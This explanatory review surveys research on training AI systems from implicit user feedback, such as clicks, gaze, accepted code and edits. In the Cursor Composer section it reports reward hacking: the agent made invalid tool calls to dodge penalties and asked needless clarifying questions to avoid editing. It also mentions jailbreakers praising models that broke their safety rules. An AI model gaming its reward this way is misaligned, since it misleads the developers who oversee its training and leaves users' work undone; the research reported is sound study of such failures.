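Zou and colleagues used behaviour logs to measure tolerance. On the shopping site Taobao, they counted clicks that led to no purchase and no saved item. On Kuaishou, they counted views in which someone watched a smaller share of a video than they usually did. On both platforms, users who showed more tolerance one week were more likely to be less active the next.

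Neither definition fits the idea very well. A shopper may enjoy comparing ten lamps before she buys one. Some of a viewer's videos will always fall below her own average, even if she likes everything in her feed, and a person who quickly leaves a dull video has not tolerated it. The Taobao result could also partly reflect regression to the mean. Someone who clicks unusually often in one week will have many clicks without a purchase, and will probably click less the following week anyway.

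An experiment on a Chinese video platform avoids this last problem. The platform's recommender had treated every click as a sign of interest. Zou and colleagues changed it so that a click followed by less viewing than usual counted as a rejection in two test groups and as a weak sign of interest in two others. Each group had 80,000 users and ran for seven days. The share of users who returned the next day rose on average in all four groups, by 0.15% to 0.67%. Total time on the platform fell by 1.2% to 1.8% in three groups and hardly changed in the fourth.

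We would expect this if some of the lost minutes had been worthless to the people who spent them. But the effects are small, and on single days the change in retention ranged from −1.82% to +2.70%. Zou and colleagues report no significance tests. If the new labels had done nothing, all four averages would still have been positive about one time in sixteen. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that people also return to apps out of habit. The platform allowed users to opt out of experimental recommendations, but they may not have known about the test or the new meaning of their shortest views.

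### Mouse and gaze during chatbot answers

Chatbot users read answers without clicking on anything, and only 1–3% press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to an estimate cited by Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*. They therefore tested whether a reader's mouse and eye movements could show which of two answers she preferred.

Chang and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. Each worker chose a topic she had probably heard of but didn't know well, and asked a chatbot at least three questions about it. Sometimes she saw one answer to each question and sometimes two from different models, side by side. About every 0.1 seconds, the website recorded the position of her mouse and of her gaze, which was estimated using her webcam. After removing 24 workers whose data or summaries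 were poor, the researchers had 1,336 tasks from 59 people, and 695 of those tasks involved a pair of answers.

The workers had consented to the recording, so their preferences did not leak in secret, despite the paper's title. Before each session, they calibrated the eye tracker by holding their heads inside a green box on the screen. They had to stay for at least 90 seconds and to rate every answer before they could ask another question. People who know they must compare two answers will probably read both more carefully than they would at home. The study shows what behaviour can reveal under these conditions, but ordinary chatbot users could behave quite differently.

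From each recording, the researchers calculated features such as

- the furthest point the worker reached in each answer
- the time she spent on each answer, and the difference and ratio between the two
- her average position in the text, over the whole answer and in 20 successive periods.

They calculated nearly all of these twice, once from the gaze and once from the mouse, and also included the lengths of the question and the answers. They then trained a *random forest*, a model that combines the predictions of many small decision trees, to predict which answer the worker had chosen. Workers tended to prefer the answer they spent more time on and read further into, though reading further made little difference once they had read most of it.

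The text alone barely helped predict these choices. A language model trained on the questions and answers was right 55% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53% without that training. These low scores are understandable because all the answers came from capable models and seldom contained errors that a newcomer to the topic would notice. With the behavioural features, accuracy rose to 64%.

The true improvement is probably smaller. Chang and colleagues reached 64% by keeping only the 50 most useful features, which they chose using all the data, including the pairs they later tested the model on. The random forest scored 61% with all the features. The standard error of accuracy on 695 pairs is nearly two percentage points, so behaviour seems to add something, but less than the 64% figure suggests. Some features also covered the time when workers were filling in their ratings, so part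 of the mouse signal may come from the act of rating.

Mouse movements were more useful than gaze: accuracy fell to 61% without the mouse data and to 63% without the gaze data. This is probably because long answers did not fit into their text boxes, so workers had to move the mouse there and scroll, and the mouse followed their eyes closely. With short answers, they could leave the mouse anywhere, and the model relied much more on gaze. The mouse signal therefore depends on the layout, and a phone app that shows a single answer has no mouse and no second box to compare.

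Behaviour was also much worse at predicting how good an answer was in absolute terms. When workers saw one answer at a time and scored it from 1 to 5, the features explained only about 5% of the variation in scores. This was partly because workers rarely changed their score within a session, and some were more generous than others. Even so, the result resembles what Joachims and colleagues found for clicks, which worked better for comparing results than for judging a single one.

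Most earlier gaze studies relied on better equipment. Chang and colleagues describe OASST-ETC, a 2025 dataset by Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, as having cleaner recordings of people reading chatbot answers, but these were made in a laboratory with special eye trackers and without recording mouse movement. They also mention that Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) used gaze to predict which of two images people preferred. Gaze may suit images, as it suits short answers, because nobody has to scroll through them.

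### Training a chatbot on mouse movements

Chang and colleagues then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with a variant of direct preference optimisation that gives more weight to pairs where the reward model is confident. GPT-4.1 mini scored the models' answers to 300 test questions before and after this training, on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Source of the preferences | Accuracy in predicting workers' choices | Average gain in score |
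|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |
| Mouse without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Gaze without mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Workers' own ratings | – | 0.11 |

The gains have standard errors of about 0.05, so the advantage of mouse data over text is unlikely to be due to chance. Longer answers often score better, but the answers became about 11% shorter, so length doesn't explain the advantage either. Oddly, adding gaze improved the predictions but nearly halved the gain. Chang and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to noise in the webcam data. GPT-4.1 mini also judged the answers by its own standard, and a model that predicts the workers' choices better won't necessarily do better by that standard.

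The difference between the results for mouse movements (0.35) and the workers' own ratings (0.11) could be due to the training method as much as to the mouse data. The ratings came without any measure of confidence, so Chang and colleagues used ordinary direct preference optimisation for them, without confidence weighting. Such weighting did little for the text-based model, but that model's predictions were hardly better than guesses, so the weighting had little to improve. Training on both kinds of preference in the same way would test whether mouse movements teach a model more than stated choices.

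The mouse-based model was also trained on those same ratings, without which it could not have linked mouse movements to preferred answers. At best, then, the study suggests that behaviour can help a developer get more out of a limited number of ratings, not that it can replace them.

Human judges checked only one of the eight models, on 30 questions. Pairs of workers compared its answers and scored them an average of 0.38 points higher after it was trained on mouse and gaze data together. They did not judge the version trained without gaze data, which had the largest gain. For the model trained on text-based predictions, the paper gives two conflicting figures for the change in overall score, −0.05 and −0.41. The judges' scores also agreed only weakly with each other.

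A further limitation is that the mouse-based model can't score an answer until somebody has read it while using a mouse. An ordinary reward model needs only the answer's text, so it can guide millions of training steps without anyone reading the results. Each new round of training with the mouse-based model would need fresh recordings, and Chang and colleagues worry that companies might collect them without asking.

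## Accepted, copied and edited suggestions

Mouse and eye movements show what held a reader's attention, but many people also put an assistant's output into their own work. Programmers press a key to accept a suggested line of code, office workers edit a drafted email before sending it, and chatbot users copy an answer into another document. These actions seem to be better evidence of preference than reading, because people have to deal with the consequences of using the output.

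### What accepting a suggestion can mean

GitHub Copilot, one of the first widely used coding assistants, shows its suggestion in grey text when the programmer pauses. She accepts it by pressing Tab or rejects it by continuing to type. The log records an acceptance the same way whether she accepts the code because it is right, because it is a useful start, because she plans to check it later, or from habit.

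In an early GitHub study of what acceptance reflects, *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) emailed a survey to 17,420 people who were trying out Copilot and matched 2,047 responses to usage logs. The survey asked whether people agreed with 12 statements, for example that Copilot made them faster or less frustrated. Of all the measures in the logs, acceptance rate correlated most strongly with the average answer, at 0.24. This weak relationship accounts for only about 6% of the variation in how productive people felt. People may also have been wrong about their productivity, since a small experiment cited in the paper found that programmers liked Copilot but finished their tasks no faster.

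Acceptance also depended on people's routines. Users in the United States accepted 21.2% of suggestions during working hours and 23.5% at weekends, but those who normally worked only on weekdays accepted fewer when they coded at a weekend. Ziegler and colleagues treat the acceptance rate only as an indicator of productivity, because a programmer whose faulty Tab key accepts 80% of suggestions by accident is probably not more productive as a result.

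In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) gave 21 people at their own organisation a coding task of up to 20 minutes to find out what programmers were doing around each suggestion. Participants then watched a recording of their own session and labelled each part with one of 12 activities, such as writing new code or checking a suggestion. One label was for accepting a suggestion without fully checking it, but planning to check it later. Programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they accepted this way, compared with 18% of those they had checked first.

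Programmers had practical reasons to accept code before checking it. Copilot often suggested one line at a time, and a line might refer to a function it had not yet suggested. Accepted code also appeared in colour, which made it easier to read. For suggestions accepted before checking, Mozannar and colleagues found that programmers spent an average of about 3 seconds checking before they pressed the key, but 15 seconds when the time afterwards was included.

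Rejections are ambiguous too. Programmers accepted only 12% of the suggestions that appeared while they were thinking about what to write next, and they may hardly have read the rest. The participants knew they were being recorded, and 11 of them had never used Copilot before, so we can't learn much from the study about people who accept suggestions from habit.

### Whether the code is still there later

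Mozannar and colleagues recommend counting how many accepted suggestions survive for some period, such as ten minutes. Ziegler and colleagues had already found that, on average, 64% of a user's accepted suggestions were unchanged after 30 seconds and 46% after ten minutes. If suggestions with minor edits count as surviving, the figures are 86% and 76%.

Acceptance was a better predictor of how productive people felt than survival was, although survival seems the stricter test. The share of accepted suggestions that were unchanged after ten minutes had no correlation with the survey answers. That share ignores rejected suggestions, so a fairer comparison counts unchanged suggestions as a share of everything Copilot showed. This measure had a correlation of 0.17, compared with 0.24 for acceptance.

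Ziegler and colleagues suggest that imperfect code can be "a useful template to tinker with", and may help more than a correct but obvious line. Such code doesn't count as surviving once the programmer has rewritten it. Another explanation is that pressing Tab and filling in the survey both reflect how people feel about the tool, while survival depends more on the code. Code can also survive because nobody has noticed a bug in it, or disappear because the plan changed.

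Companies now measure both how often users accept suggestions and how much of the accepted code they keep. GitHub's *The road to better completions* (2025) reports that a new Copilot model had a 12% higher acceptance rate and 20% more "accepted and retained characters". Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tracks a "Keep Rate", the share of its agent's changes that remain in a user's code after fixed intervals.

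### When to show a suggestion

An unwanted suggestion costs the programmer time even if she rejects it. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked out when the interruption is worthwhile. Under their assumptions, an assistant should show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above

(time to check it + time spent waiting for it) / (time to write the code after rejecting it − time to edit it after accepting it)

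Suppose a suggestion appears instantly, and a programmer needs 5 seconds to check it, 10 seconds to fix it if she accepts it, and 30 seconds to write the code herself. The threshold is then 5 / (30 − 10) = 25%.

These times proved too hard to estimate from logs, so Mozannar and colleagues predicted only the chance of acceptance. They used two weeks of Copilot logs from 535 Microsoft programmers, who had consented to the use of their data. The logs came from everyday work before the research began, so the programmers had no reason to behave differently for the study. A filter that hid the suggestions least likely to be accepted could have removed about 25% of all suggestions, and programmers had rejected 95% of the ones it would have hidden. However, nobody programmed with the filter in this test, and a rejected suggestion may still have given a programmer an idea.

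Whether programmers accepted a suggestion also depended on what they were doing. On data from the 21 programmers in the earlier study, a model predicted acceptance correctly 62% of the time without their activity labels and 84% of the time with them. Part of this gain is circular, because some labels, such as the one for deferred checking, already imply what the programmer did with the suggestion.

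Acceptance is a riskier guide to *which* suggestion to show. Ziegler and colleagues warned that cutting a suggestion in half and offering the halves one after the other would probably turn one acceptance into two, with little or no benefit to the user. The start of a suggestion is also more likely to be right than the whole. Mozannar and colleagues tested this by taking correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cutting each off at every possible point and checking which version their model rated most likely to be accepted. When the model was given at least the first line of the solution, its top-rated version was among the shortest fifth of the remaining options in over 60 problems, and in at least 40 of these it was only the first word or symbol. Some of this bias towards short suggestions may come from the training data, since Copilot may have tended to show them.

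### Training on live acceptances

Cursor trains directly on its users' acceptances. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained the method with a simplified example in which the model earns

- 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts
- −0.25 for a suggestion that she rejects
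- 0 for showing nothing.

If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The model therefore gets the most reward on average by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and other factors.

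This kind of reinforcement learning needs reactions to the current version of the model, because an older version would have made different suggestions. Cursor therefore releases a new version and collects users' reactions to it within about two hours. A programmer who presses Tab to accept a suggestion knows that an AI wrote it, but may not know that her keypress could help train a new version the same day.

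The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, users who worked as much as before would have accepted about as many suggestions and rejected far fewer. This is probably a benefit, because unwanted suggestions are distracting, but it doesn't show that users wrote better code. The data also can't show when a suggestion would have helped but never appeared, because the model gets a reward of 0 for suggesting nothing, whether or not the user wanted help.

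Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands to carry out whole tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) that they turn users' responses into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. In a test against the previous version, the new version's edits were 2.28% more likely to persist in users' code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which could explain some of the drop in complaints. Cursor gives no margins of error for these figures.

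Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. To read a file or run a command, an agent has to make a "tool call" in the right format. The team had been discarding examples with invalid calls, so these could never earn a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In another case, Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on its edits and it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Such questions are useful when a request is unclear, but Composer was making fewer and fewer edits. The team noticed this while monitoring it and changed the reward.

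Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such exploits easier to catch than training on simulated tasks, because real users are trying to get something done. They reason that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. The clarifying questions show how much the argument depends on that condition. Users may well have been annoyed by the questions, but the reward didn't reflect that, and the team had to find the problem by watching how often Composer edited code.

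Cursor has used synthetic tasks as well as live reactions, with 25 times as many for Composer 2.5, released in 2026, as for Composer 2. In some of these tasks, the agent had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program, and automated tests determined the reward. The model found exploits here too. Tests can show that code works, but not whether a user wanted it.

### Learning from edits

If a user changes a draft before sending it, the changes show what she wanted instead. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, treat the amount of editing as something an assistant should reduce over time. They measure it by *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the final text. They count tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, but this example counts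 words. If an assistant writes "Dear Ms Lee, please find the report attached" and the user changes it to "Hi Ana, report attached", she has replaced two words and deleted four, so the distance is 6.

The measure reflects effort better than importance. Correcting a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday scores only 1, although the mistake could have seriously disrupted someone's week. An unedited draft scores 0 even if the user was too busy to improve it or the draft changed her mind about what to write.

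Gao and colleagues' method, CIPHER, learns preferences from edits without changing the language model. When a user makes a substantial edit, CIPHER asks the model to describe a preference that would explain the changes, such as "bullet points" or "informal tone", and stores the description with the document. For a new document, it finds the most similar earlier ones, combines their descriptions and adds the result to the model's instructions. Users can read and correct these descriptions, which is hard to do with a reward model.

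The main tests used GPT-4 in place of a human user. The researchers gave it different hidden preferences for different kinds of document, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a question-and-answer style for film reviews. Across 200 documents, the best versions of CIPHER reduced the total edit distance by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing. But the simulated user still made four to five times as many changes as when the assistant knew the true preferences from the start.

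Three people also edited a small set of summaries. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true preference. The researchers had told them which preference to apply, so the experiment tested whether CIPHER could follow that preference but not whether it could discover their own.

A single edit can train a model in several ways. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, describe three:

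- as an example to imitate, with the edited text as the correct answer
- as a comparison, with the edited text preferred to the draft
- as a cost, which reinforcement learning tries to reduce.

Imitation works best if people fix everything they dislike. If they fix only the worst problems, the edited text is still flawed, but it is probably better than the draft, so the comparison remains valid. Misra and colleagues trained models with both methods, using simulated users who applied either all or only some of their preferences, and then tested the models on a user who applied them all. The figures are edits per word of the draft, so lower is better.

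| Training method | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Comparison | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As expected, imitation did much worse on summaries when it learned from a partial editor. Combining the methods helped greatly with summaries but not with emails, so a developer can't assume that using more of the information in an edit will give a better model. Misra and colleagues leave tests with human editors to future work. Real people also edit for reasons that have little to do with a draft's quality, for instance to add a fact the assistant could not have known.

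### Learning from copying

People don't usually edit a chatbot's answer inside the chat window, but they may copy it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ImplicitRM, a method for training a reward model on copying and similar actions. It addresses two problems: an uncopied answer, like an unclicked link, may still have been useful, and people are much more likely to copy some kinds of answer than others.

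Suppose answer A explains how to write a spreadsheet formula and answer B offers advice after an argument with a friend. Each satisfies 60% of its readers. Half of A's satisfied readers copy it, but only 5% of B's do, so the copy rates are 30% and 3%. A reward model trained to treat every uncopied answer as a failure would score A ten times as high as B.

If a developer knew the propensities, inverse propensity weighting would solve the problem, because 0.30 / 0.50 and 0.03 / 0.05 both equal 0.60. A search engine can estimate the effect of position by swapping two results, but a chatbot company has no similar way to change how inclined people are to copy advice about a friend. ImplicitRM therefore estimates satisfaction and propensity together.

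In its model, a reader copies an answer only if she is satisfied and also inclined to copy an answer of that kind. This divides readers into four groups. For every 1,000 readers of each answer, the numbers are:

| Group | Answer A | Answer B | Copied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied and inclined to copy | 300 | 30 | Yes |
| Dissatisfied, but would have copied a good answer | 200 | 20 | No |
| Satisfied but not inclined to copy | 300 | 570 | No |
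| Dissatisfied and not inclined to copy | 200 | 380 | No |

The log separates only the top row from the other three. Of the 700 people who did not copy A, 300 (43%) were satisfied, compared with 570 of the 970 (59%) who did not copy B. ImplicitRM estimates the satisfied share and counts each uncopied answer as partly a success and partly a failure.

Let s be the model's current estimate of the chance that a reader is satisfied, and c its estimate of the chance that she is inclined to copy. The weight w is the probability that she was satisfied, given what she did:

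w = 1 if she copied the answer

w = s(1 − c) / (1 − sc) if she did not

Training then adjusts s to reduce the error

−[w · log(s) + (1 − w) · log(1 − s)]

and adjusts c with a matching formula. It recalculates the weights and repeats the process. With the correct estimates, A's 300 copies count as 300 successes and its 700 uncopied readings add 700 × 0.43 ≈ 300 more. B gets 30 + 970 × 0.59 ≈ 600. Both come out at 60%, as they should.

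Wang and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased if the group probabilities are right, but this is a large assumption. Suppose the model initially estimates that B satisfies only 6% of readers and that half of those readers are inclined to copy it. These estimates also predict a copy rate of 3%. The weight for an uncopied reading is then 0.06 × 0.5 / 0.97 ≈ 0.031, and the total number of successes is 30 + 970 × 0.031 ≈ 60. The result is 6% again, so B's copy rate does not correct the estimate. ImplicitRM can correct such errors only by using patterns across many different answers or what the underlying language model has already learned.

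The tests only simulated copying, so they can't show how well this would work with real users. Wang and colleagues took three datasets with explicit ratings, simplified the ratings to good or bad, and simulated whether a reader would act on each good answer. They then measured how well the reward models recovered the original ratings, using R², the share of the variation in ratings that a model explains.

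| Dataset | Uncopied answers treated as failures | Best alternative method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Existing methods also achieved most of the improvement over the simple approach. On two of the datasets, some of them had a smaller average error than ImplicitRM, but a lower R². Correction helped most when copying was rare. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over the simple approach was about 0.65 when 10% of good answers led to an action, and about 0.10 when 90% did.

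Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train two chatbots to avoid harmful answers. On one safety test, a chatbot trained with ImplicitRM scored 0.93, against 0.84 with the simple approach and 0.91 with the best alternative. The simulated readers copied answers that the dataset rated as safe. But a real person who asks for dangerous instructions would presumably copy the dangerous answer, so training on that behaviour could make the chatbot less safe.

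ImplicitRM also assumes that readers like every answer they copy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes click by mistake, but people can also copy a bad answer on purpose, for example to ask a coworker what is wrong with it.

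## Follow-up messages in conversations with chatbots

A chatbot user who neither copies nor edits an answer may still react to it in her next message. Suppose she asks for a chart of monthly sales and gets one without axis labels. She might rephrase her request, point out the missing labels, write "that's wrong", ask whether the figures are in dollars, say thanks, or change the subject. She is trying to get a better chart rather than rate the first one, but every reply except the change of subject suggests how well it served her. Unlike a click or a copied answer, her reply can also explain what was wrong.

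*UPSHIFT* (2026) states the assumption behind learning from such messages: on average, people intervene to get a next answer they will like better. It allows for exceptions, since a message may simply continue the task, and people change their minds about what they want.

### Finding feedback in public logs

Most of this research uses two public collections of conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people try out and compare models. WildChat comes from people who used OpenAI's GPT models for free in exchange for agreeing to have their conversations recorded and shared. Both groups knew they were talking to an AI, but they may not have expected that a complaint about one answer would later be used to train a different model.

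In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) divided feedback into five kinds and looked for them in 300 LMSYS conversations. After they removed offensive and non-English conversations, 223 remained. Of these, 77 (35%) contained feedback, with 101 cases in all.

| Kind of feedback | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "Actually, I wanted…" | 37 |
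| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Pointing out an error and how to fix it | "No, I wanted you to…" | 18 |
| Pointing out an error only | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praise or thanks | "Thank you" | 9 |

Users rarely praise the chatbot, probably because, unlike a correction, praise can't get them a better answer. The boundaries between the other kinds of follow-up are debatable. Don-Yehiya and colleagues count a request for clarification as mildly negative, but "Are you sure?" may come from a user who is happy with the answer and wants to check it. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) labels such requests separately from criticism, as it does requests to continue an unfinished answer.

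Reading a million conversations by hand is impractical, so researchers ask a language model to find the feedback. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' test conversations, the model marked 134 passages, of which 58 were correct, and missed 43 of the 101 real cases. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used a better prompt with GPT-4o mini, but when the model had to label every message in a conversation, it found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it marked had none. Models trained on these labels therefore learn from many messages that were not feedback.

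Estimates of how common feedback is vary widely. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. But the LMSYS conversations in their sample were ones in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. In WildFeedback, a dataset made from WildChat, GPT-4 judged users dissatisfied in 12% of about 89,000 conversations and satisfied in 5%.

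### Who replies and who says nothing

Only about a third of the LMSYS conversations contain a second message from the user. The others may have ended because the first answer was all the user needed, because the user gave up, or because something unrelated interrupted the conversation.

Even among users who continue the conversation, dissatisfied users are more likely to complain than satisfied users are to give praise. Suppose 700 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 300 are not, and that 5% of the satisfied users say thanks while 40% of the dissatisfied ones complain. The log then contains 35 thanks and 120 complaints, so 77% of the feedback is negative although 70% of the users were satisfied. Of the 845 users who gave no feedback, 665 (79%) were satisfied. If the response rates were different, most of the silent users could be dissatisfied, and researchers can't tell from the log alone whether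 they are.

*Learning through Discernment* (2026) gives no score when the verdict is unclear. Its labelling instructions count silence, moving on without comment, sarcasm, hedging, and thanks for the effort rather than the result as unclear. When a conversation with a shopping assistant ends, *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) uses whether the customer bought something in place of the missing reply. A purchase is a clearer signal than silence, but a customer may get excellent advice and still buy nothing because everything was too expensive.

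### Poor answers and incomplete requests

A complaint doesn't always mean the answer was bad. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, the first recipe may have been a good answer to the original request.

In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) base a training method on this distinction. They split each message into its separate points. A point, such as a factual correction, is a "Fix" if every good answer to the original request would have met it. It is a "Spec" if it only expresses a preference among good answers, such as a wish for an analogy from the kitchen. Anything else, including an unrelated request for a poem, is "Null", and the model doesn't learn from it. In real conversations from WildChat, one model classified 19% of points as Fix, 43% as Spec and 38% as Null. By this count, users added wishes more often than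 they pointed out faults, although the model that classified the points was also the one being trained.

Liu and colleagues scored users' prompts on seven qualities, such as specificity. In LMSYS, prompts that led to negative feedback averaged 0.23, compared with 0.31 for random prompts, so poor prompts may explain some of the negative feedback. In WildChat, the two averages were almost equal. Refusals explain little of the negative feedback in either collection, because they made up less than 3% of answers and were about as common before negative feedback as elsewhere.

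Praise was also a questionable signal. The LMSYS prompts that led to it had the lowest average quality, 0.18. Many came from people who were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and praised it when it cooperated. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would also reward the ones that broke those rules.

### Whether the content of a complaint helps

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint is useful beyond the fact that someone complained. They took conversations with negative feedback and had GPT-4o mini, which was stronger than most of the original models, write two new versions of the answer. They gave it only the user's request for one version, and added the original answer and the complaint for the other.

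They trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to give these new answers to the original requests, using 20,000 conversations for each version. They tested the trained models on MTBench, 80 short two-part questions that researchers designed, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which come from real users and are about five times as long. GPT-4 graded the answers.

| Conversations and model | MTBench, request only | MTBench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
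|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint improved three of the four MTBench scores but lowered all four WildBench scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that one reason is that WildBench requests are usually complete and clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow them less closely. In the pasta example, the new answer is a vegan recipe, but the request paired with it in training mentions only pasta, so the model could learn to leave out the cheese for people who never asked it to.

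### Whether AI judges miss the improvement

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend returned to the question in September 2026 with *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They argue that feedback does improve answers, but that the AI judges in such studies fail to detect the improvement.

To know for certain what was wrong with an answer, the researchers added the errors themselves. They started with answers by o3, an OpenAI model, to 500 hard questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic. Another model added one error to each answer in four ways: reversing cause and effect, leaving out a crucial detail, swapping a name or number, or reversing a logical condition. For example, a database command to delete inactive users became a command to delete all users. People who checked 64 of these answers agreed that 92% were wrong. The model also wrote a short complaint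 in the style of a casual user, explaining how to fix the error.

Two models then revised the answers, with and without the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 96% of the errors with the complaint and 86% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 81% and 49% (the paper also gives 78% and 43%). Even a complaint of just "wrong" raised the share of errors fixed by about 3 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen.

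Yet when Gemini 3.1 Pro compared Gemini 3 Flash's two revisions, it chose the one made without the complaint 38% of the time and the one made with it 27% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. Some of these choices were reasonable, because both revisions had often fixed the error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore looked at the 205 cases where only the revision made with the complaint had fixed it. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose that revision just 55% of the time.

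The same judge almost always preferred an original answer to its corrupted copy, so it could spot these errors when nothing else had changed. Two full revisions differ in many ways, and the ones made without a complaint more often improved style, which may have distracted the judge from the error. Judges also seem to miss the same errors as the models they judge. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose the correct one 88% of the time if Gemini itself had been able to fix the error without the complaint, and 72% if it had needed the complaint.

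This is strong evidence that an accurate complaint helps a model fix an answer, and that an AI judge can overlook the fix. But it explains only part of the 2025 result. Liu and colleagues also used a reward model to compare their new answers directly. Given only the original request, the reward model chose the answers written with the complaint 19% of the time for LMSYS and 9% for WildChat. When it was also given the complaint, those figures rose to 48% and 44%. The judge in the 2026 study was not given the complaint, so its failure resembles the first condition. Telling a judge what the user wanted seems to remove most of the bias, but the answers written with the complaint were still chosen less than half the time.

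The 2026 study also did no training, although Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to training. Poor grading alone would not easily explain the 2025 training results, because GPT-4 graded both tests and its grades showed gains on MTBench. GPT-4 may have been worse at grading WildBench's harder questions, but that would more likely hide a gain than produce a fall from 51.7 to 31.8.

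Real complaints are also less reliable than the ones in the experiment. On 1,000 real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash's revisions addressed the complaint 89% of the time when the model was shown it and 70% when it was not. However, an AI judge made these assessments, and on real data its agreement with a human was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A revision can also address a complaint without improving the answer, since users can be wrong.

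The two studies may be largely compatible. Before testing real complaints, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed those that reflected one person's taste or situation, 52% of the total, while Liu and colleagues trained on all of theirs. If personal wishes cause the harm, removing them or learning them separately should help, and Li and colleagues provide some evidence that it does. In their method, one part of the model learns from Fix points, and a second part decides whether a wish like those in the Spec points suits the new request. When they trained a single part on both, the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 69.7% to 67.6%. The difference is small, but IFEval checks answers by fixed rules, so an AI judge's taste can't explain it.

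### Starting from dissatisfaction

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, make use of the fact that complaints outnumber thanks. Direct preference optimisation needs a better and a worse answer to each request. The logs contain plenty of answers that users disliked but few that they clearly liked, so DRIFT takes the worse answer from the log and has the model write the better one:

1. Collect requests whose answers left users dissatisfied, and treat those answers as rejected.
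2. Prepare the model by training it on 491 cases in which a dissatisfied user was satisfied by a revised answer.
3. Show the model each conversation, including the complaint, and ask for an improved answer. Treat this answer as preferred.
4. Train the model on these pairs, then repeat step 3 with the updated model.

In methods where the model writes both answers, the two can become so similar that the model learns little from comparing them. DRIFT avoids this because its rejected answers stay the same while the model improves.

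After two rounds, Qwen2.5-7B's WildBench score rose from 48.7 to 51.7, and the 14B version's rose from 55.1 to 58.3. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's, the 7B model's win rate rose from 38% to 47%. After a correction for length, it rose only from 40% to 43%, so much of the gain probably came from writing longer answers.

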